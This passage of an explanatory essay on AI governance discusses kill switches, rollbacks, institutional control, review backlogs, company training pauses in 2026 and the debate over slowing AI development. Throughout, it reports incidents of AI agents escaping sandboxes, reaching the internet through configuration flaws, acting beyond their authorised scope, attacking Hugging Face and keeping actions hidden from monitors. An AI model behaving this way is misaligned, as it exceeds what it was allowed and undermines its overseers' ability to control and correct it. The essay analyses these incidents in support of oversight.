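Finally, a harm may be new. In its review of environmental risks, *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that the newness of the way harm is caused predicts trouble for regulators better than the newness of the technology. Chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, had seemed harmless for decades when two chemists showed in 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer. Governments took until 1987 to agree on limits, partly because people first had to accept the mechanism. The paper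 also lists artificial intelligence among the technologies that are hard to regulate because one name covers many different activities and dangers.

The message board that OpenAI's agents built matched nothing on California's list of reportable incidents, and the staff who found it in June didn't recognise it as a danger. To catch such cases, a law could require companies to report any agent behaviour that they had not intended and could not explain, even if it hurt nobody. The aviation industry collects reports of small failures in much the same way. Under such a law, regulators would receive many reports of trivial oddities, and they would need enough staff to pick out cases like the message board.

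## Stopping, undoing and slowing AI systems

A regulator who spotted something like the message board in a company's report would still need a way to act on it. People can stop a running system, undo what it has done, or slow the development of new systems so that checking can catch up. They may have one of these powers without the others. In July 2026 OpenAI could end its agents' runs, but it could not undo the exposure of the files they had copied from Hugging Face.

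### Stopping a running agent

An agent whose work is spread over many copies is harder to stop than a program on one computer, because a stop order has to reach every copy. If each of *n* copies stops with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that all of them stop is *q*^*n*. For 700 copies, about the number that joined the attack on Hugging Face, that chance is about 50 percent even if each copy has a 99.9 percent chance of stopping. If one surviving copy could start others and their number doubled every hour, there would be 700 again in less than ten hours.

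A better switch cuts off something that every copy needs. Agents call their model at each step of their reasoning, so a company that runs the model on its own servers can stop all the copies at once by refusing those calls. Refusing calls doesn't stop ordinary programs that the agents have left behind. The package that Claude uploaded to PyPI, for example, could run on other people's computers without Claude. The switch is also useless once the developer publishes the model's weights or somebody steals them, because anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines.

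Stopping halfway can do damage too. Suppose an agent is moving a hospital's records to a new database and deletes each old record once it has copied it. A sudden stop would leave some patients' records in one database and some in the other. Engineers can define safe stopping points and have the system finish or reverse the current step before it halts. Software separate from the agent should handle this, because otherwise people depend on the agent's cooperation just when they have reason to doubt it.

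Users may also rely on the service. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, but so many users objected that the company restored it for paying customers within days. A hospital or bank that had built its work around an agent would have a much stronger complaint. People are less likely to shut a system down if doing so causes a new emergency, so organisations that depend on agents need a way to work without them for a while.

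### Undoing what an agent has done

A *rollback* returns files, software or a model to an earlier saved state. It works for things the company holds and has saved. If an AI system has sent an email that somebody has read, or a payment to another bank, people can only try to make up for it by sending a correction or asking for the money back.

A rollback also needs a saved state from before the fault began. Suppose a company saves its systems every night and keeps the copies for 30 days. If an agent creates a hidden account and nobody notices for 55 days, every copy contains the account. If the company kept its copies for a year, it could go back far enough, but it would lose 55 days of legitimate work. The same is true of models. OpenAI had trained some of its agents while the message board was available, so a clean version would have to date from before the board existed, and OpenAI would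 have to repeat the later training.

The number of irreversible actions that an agent takes before people stop it is

actions per hour × share that nobody can undo × hours until the stop.

On 19 July, OpenAI took five and a half hours to get from an alert to the first shutdown. In that time, an agent that takes 100 actions an hour, 2 percent of them irreversible, would take 11 irreversible actions. A faster response would reduce that number. Holding each irreversible action in a queue for six hours would reduce it to zero, provided the stop still came within five and a half hours of the first bad action. The other 98 percent of actions could go ahead without delay. However, it is hard to recognise which actions are irreversible, since even opening a web page can leak data, as in McCann's example.

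### Who may say no

A switch is useful only if somebody decides to use it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) separates technical control from institutional control. Technical control is whether people can monitor, constrain or stop a system. Institutional control is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so. The paper defines control as the capacity of such people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or interrupt the action while this can still change the outcome. They must also be accountable if they fail to act. If an action is irreversible, they have to exercise control before it happens.

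OpenAI's on-call staff were technically able to stop the run when they let it continue on 27 June. It was apparently less clear who had the authority to stop it, since the company only later began to write rules on who may pause an activity.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want every consequential decision to have a named owner, including early decisions such as which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. Before anyone acts on a decision, a record should show who supplied the evidence, who challenged it, who decided, and whether people can still stop and undo the result. A named owner might refuse every risk for fear of blame, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by turning away the sickest patients. They therefore want any later review to judge how the decision was made rather than how it turned out, for instance by checking whether the owner had answered warnings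 in writing.

Rosenbacke and colleagues would apply the same idea to agents, which keep following an instruction after the person who gave it has moved on. Each agent would have an owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions it needs, and an expiry date on which it stops unless somebody renews it. An expiry date is useful because it stops an agent even if everybody has forgotten about it. In a survey they cite, 82 percent of organisations had found unapproved agents running. The survey was done for a company that sells control tools, and they advise treating it as rough.

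They propose an outside supervisor with an employee's access, independent funding and the power to stop training runs above a certain size, releases of models above a certain ability, and the use of agents outside a sandbox (a closed test environment). The companies would pay into a common fund so that none of them paid its own supervisor. The supervisor would have far more power than *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work inside a company and can look and report but can't stop anything. The proposal would also give outsiders more than the intermittent oversight that Gardhouse and colleagues say leaves regulators poorly equipped to intervene in what agents do.

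A supervisor may not use its power to stop something. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years, but it never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. The three powers listed cover only decisions by people, and nobody at OpenAI decided to let the agents out of their sandbox in July. A supervisor would also need the power to stop a running evaluation.

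This plan also fails once a model's weights are published, because a supervisor inside a company cannot oversee people who run the model elsewhere. Nobody has tried the whole plan at an AI company. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that the theories they draw on do not establish that it would work, and for now they ask companies only to publish who holds each power.

### Time to build and time to check

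They also want companies to publish, for each new generation of models, how long it takes from the start of training until the model is ready for release, and how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review whose contents it fixed beforehand. If the review takes longer than development, unanswered questions about one model may carry over into the next, a backlog they call *review debt*.

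Suppose that a new leading model appears every 7 weeks, a full check takes 10, and one team does all the checking. In a year, 52/7 ≈ 7.4 models appear and the team checks 52/10 = 5.2, so it ends the year about two models behind. In general, if a model appears every *b* weeks, a check takes *c* weeks and there are *m* teams, the backlog after *t* weeks is

*t* × (1/*b* − *m*/*c*),

or zero if the teams can keep up.

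The delay grows faster than you would expect from the backlog. If the first model appears in week 0, the eighth appears in week 49, but the team doesn't finish checking it until week 80, when four newer models are already out.

| Arrangement | Backlog after a year | When the check of a model ends |
|---|---|---|
| One team, 10-week check, new model every 7 weeks | 2.2 models | Later each time, and 31 weeks after release for the eighth model |
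| Two teams, each checking a different model | None | 10 weeks after release, when the next model has been out for 3 |
| Two teams sharing each check, which then takes 7 weeks | None | As the next model appears |
| One team, new model every 10 weeks | None | As the next model appears |

A second team working separately therefore clears the queue, but each check still finishes too late to affect the next model. If the teams share each check instead, they shorten only the work that can be divided. In the table, 4 of the 10 weeks are for long-running tests that can't go any faster, and the two teams split the other 6.

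A single pause helps for a while, but permanently slower releases would help much more. Six weeks without a new model would let one team reduce its backlog by 0.6 of a model, but once releases resumed at the old pace, the backlog would return to its previous size after 14 weeks.

These numbers are illustrative, and real ones would need careful reading because companies could start the building clock late or define the review so narrowly that it always finishes on time. A long review can also be a bad one. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore treat the two clocks as a warning sign. They would have each company state in advance which checks it must finish before taking the next step, and that rule, not the ratio of the clocks, would determine when to pause.

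### How far AI already speeds up its own development

The gap will widen if AI speeds up the building of AI systems more than it speeds up the work of checking them. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. The full form of this is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better successors without human involvement.

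The companies' own figures support part of the claim. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In a later post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company says Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 percent in February. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company has an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks a skilled researcher would take a few days to do.

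None of these figures measures how much sooner the next model arrives. If writing code takes 40 percent of a project's time and AI makes it five times as fast, the project still takes 60 + 8 = 68 percent as long as before. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the project would take 60 percent as long, because people would still have to choose experiments, wait for computers to run them and interpret the results.

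There is also counter-evidence. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results.

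Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and by about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. That is fast, but not the sharp acceleration Amodei describes. The index can't rule one out, though, because models that companies built with this summer's tools may not be on sale yet. AI clearly does a large share of the work now, but it is still uncertain how much time this saves.

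### What the companies paused in 2026

OpenAI paused training twice. In August, it halted some training and moved resources to safety work after one of its unreleased models escaped its sandbox, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. In September, it stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet.

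| Activity | Pause | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning for models meant for release | Two weeks in August | Pause over |
| OpenAI's largest planned training run | Until 28 August | Resumed |
| Training of OpenAI's most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Resumed |
| OpenAI's public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | Shelved in September |
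| First main training stage of Anthropic's next model | November to January | On hold |

OpenAI made good use of its 11-day pause in September by having teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, partly through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI says it repaired these flaws and found no easy way for agents to reach the internet undetected by its monitors.

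Outsiders have not fully confirmed this. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research announced on 22 October that an earlier pilot review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI also decided itself when it was safe to resume training.

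OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Shelving a release protects customers from such a model, but the model might still reach outside organisations during further tests, as happened to Hugging Face.

Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off its next model's *pretraining* by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had set up restricted computing clusters to protect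 its models' weights from theft. It had also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

Smaller-scale research continues and makes up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, though it had kept releasing new models in recent months.

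Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If a full check took ten weeks, 14 days would cover a fifth of it. The company calls its measures experiments rather than permanent commitments, so it could drop them if they became too burdensome.

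### Proposals for a slower pace

Employees of leading AI companies called for slower progress in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei's September essay cites the letter and proposes that companies admit embedded evaluators, that democratic governments and companies agree on standards and limits, and that the United States try to coordinate with China. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet. If his guess is right, there is time for two to five ten-week checks before then.

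Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei adds five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and a limit on the pace of the frontier as a whole. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use of a model, which embedded evaluators can't do. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work. That is about long enough for the ten-week check. The law would also block models that passed certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety, but Amodei doesn't suggest what those levels should be.

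Within hours, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, responded by proposing limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with the limits rising as safety methods improve (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)). They would set the limits partly by *perplexity*, a version of the training error that scaling laws predict. A perplexity of eight means that a model's predictions of the next piece of text are on average as uncertain as a guess among eight equally likely options.

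Perplexity suits a limit because developers can measure it early and cheaply. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's proposal doesn't set an initial limit, name a verifier or specify a penalty. It relies on agreement among companies, while Amodei wants a law because a single company that refused to cooperate could endanger everybody.

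Governments have so far agreed on less. On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Four days earlier the United States had announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents, and a dialogue whose next exchange was due by November. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei applauds the channel and the encouragement of further cooperation, but mentions no agreement with China on the pace of development. The channel could help each country learn sooner of an accident in the other, but it does nothing to slow development.

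### The case against slowing down

The most common objection to slowing down is competition. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to rivals, and the world may be no safer. OpenAI says its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow similar standards. Investors also expect a return on enormous spending, and Anthropic has had to answer to public shareholders since 19 November.

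Amodei replies that good practice spreads because job candidates tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, and those companies then take an interest in it. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by staying in front, Anthropic also pushes its rivals to race towards more powerful AI. Both effects are probably real, but nobody has measured which is larger. An agreement among companies would remove much of the competitive disadvantage, but some such agreements may be illegal without government support, because competition law is meant to stop rivals from jointly holding back products.

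Some object that if American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would carry on and take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American ones closely. Chinese companies learn from American models' answers and copy proven methods. If American companies held new models back for six months, Chinese companies would have about six months' less material to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. Restricting American computing power would shrink the lead more, but probably wouldn't eliminate it.

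The objection that China would catch up is a strong argument against one country slowing down alone for years, but a weak one against delays of weeks or months. A six-week delay would use up only about a fifth of a lead of six and a half months, even if Chinese companies didn't slow down at all. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that only a slowdown of many years would make the risk very small, and that the United States therefore needs a deal with China. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate, and to resume slowly if the talks fail. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

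Slowing down also postpones benefits. Amodei thinks AI could help cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose AI will lead to treatments that save 100,000 lives a year. A six-week delay would then lead to about 11,500 deaths, and a ten-year delay to a million. If a catastrophe would kill 100 million people, the six-week delay would save more lives than it loses, on average, if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.012 percentage points. The ten-year delay would have to lower it by more than one percentage point. These numbers are invented to illustrate that whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much safer the extra time makes people.

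How much a delay in AI development helps depends on what developers do with the time. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to show the faults that researchers now need to study. Today's models do show them, and he believes one or two extra years of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland doubts that researchers are that close to making superintelligent AI safe with high confidence. If he is right, a short delay would still help researchers repair known faults, but it wouldn't give them that confidence.

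Finally, promises to slow down are hard to verify. A company can announce a delay and continue the work under another name, and a government can do the same in secret. Embedded evaluators are meant to solve this within companies, and Amodei calls them the key step for verifying any promise about pace. Between countries, Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the 1987 agreement that let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's missile sites, where they could count the missiles. Data centres are also large and hard to hide, but an inspector who counts the chips in one still doesn't know whether they are being used to serve customers or to train the next model.
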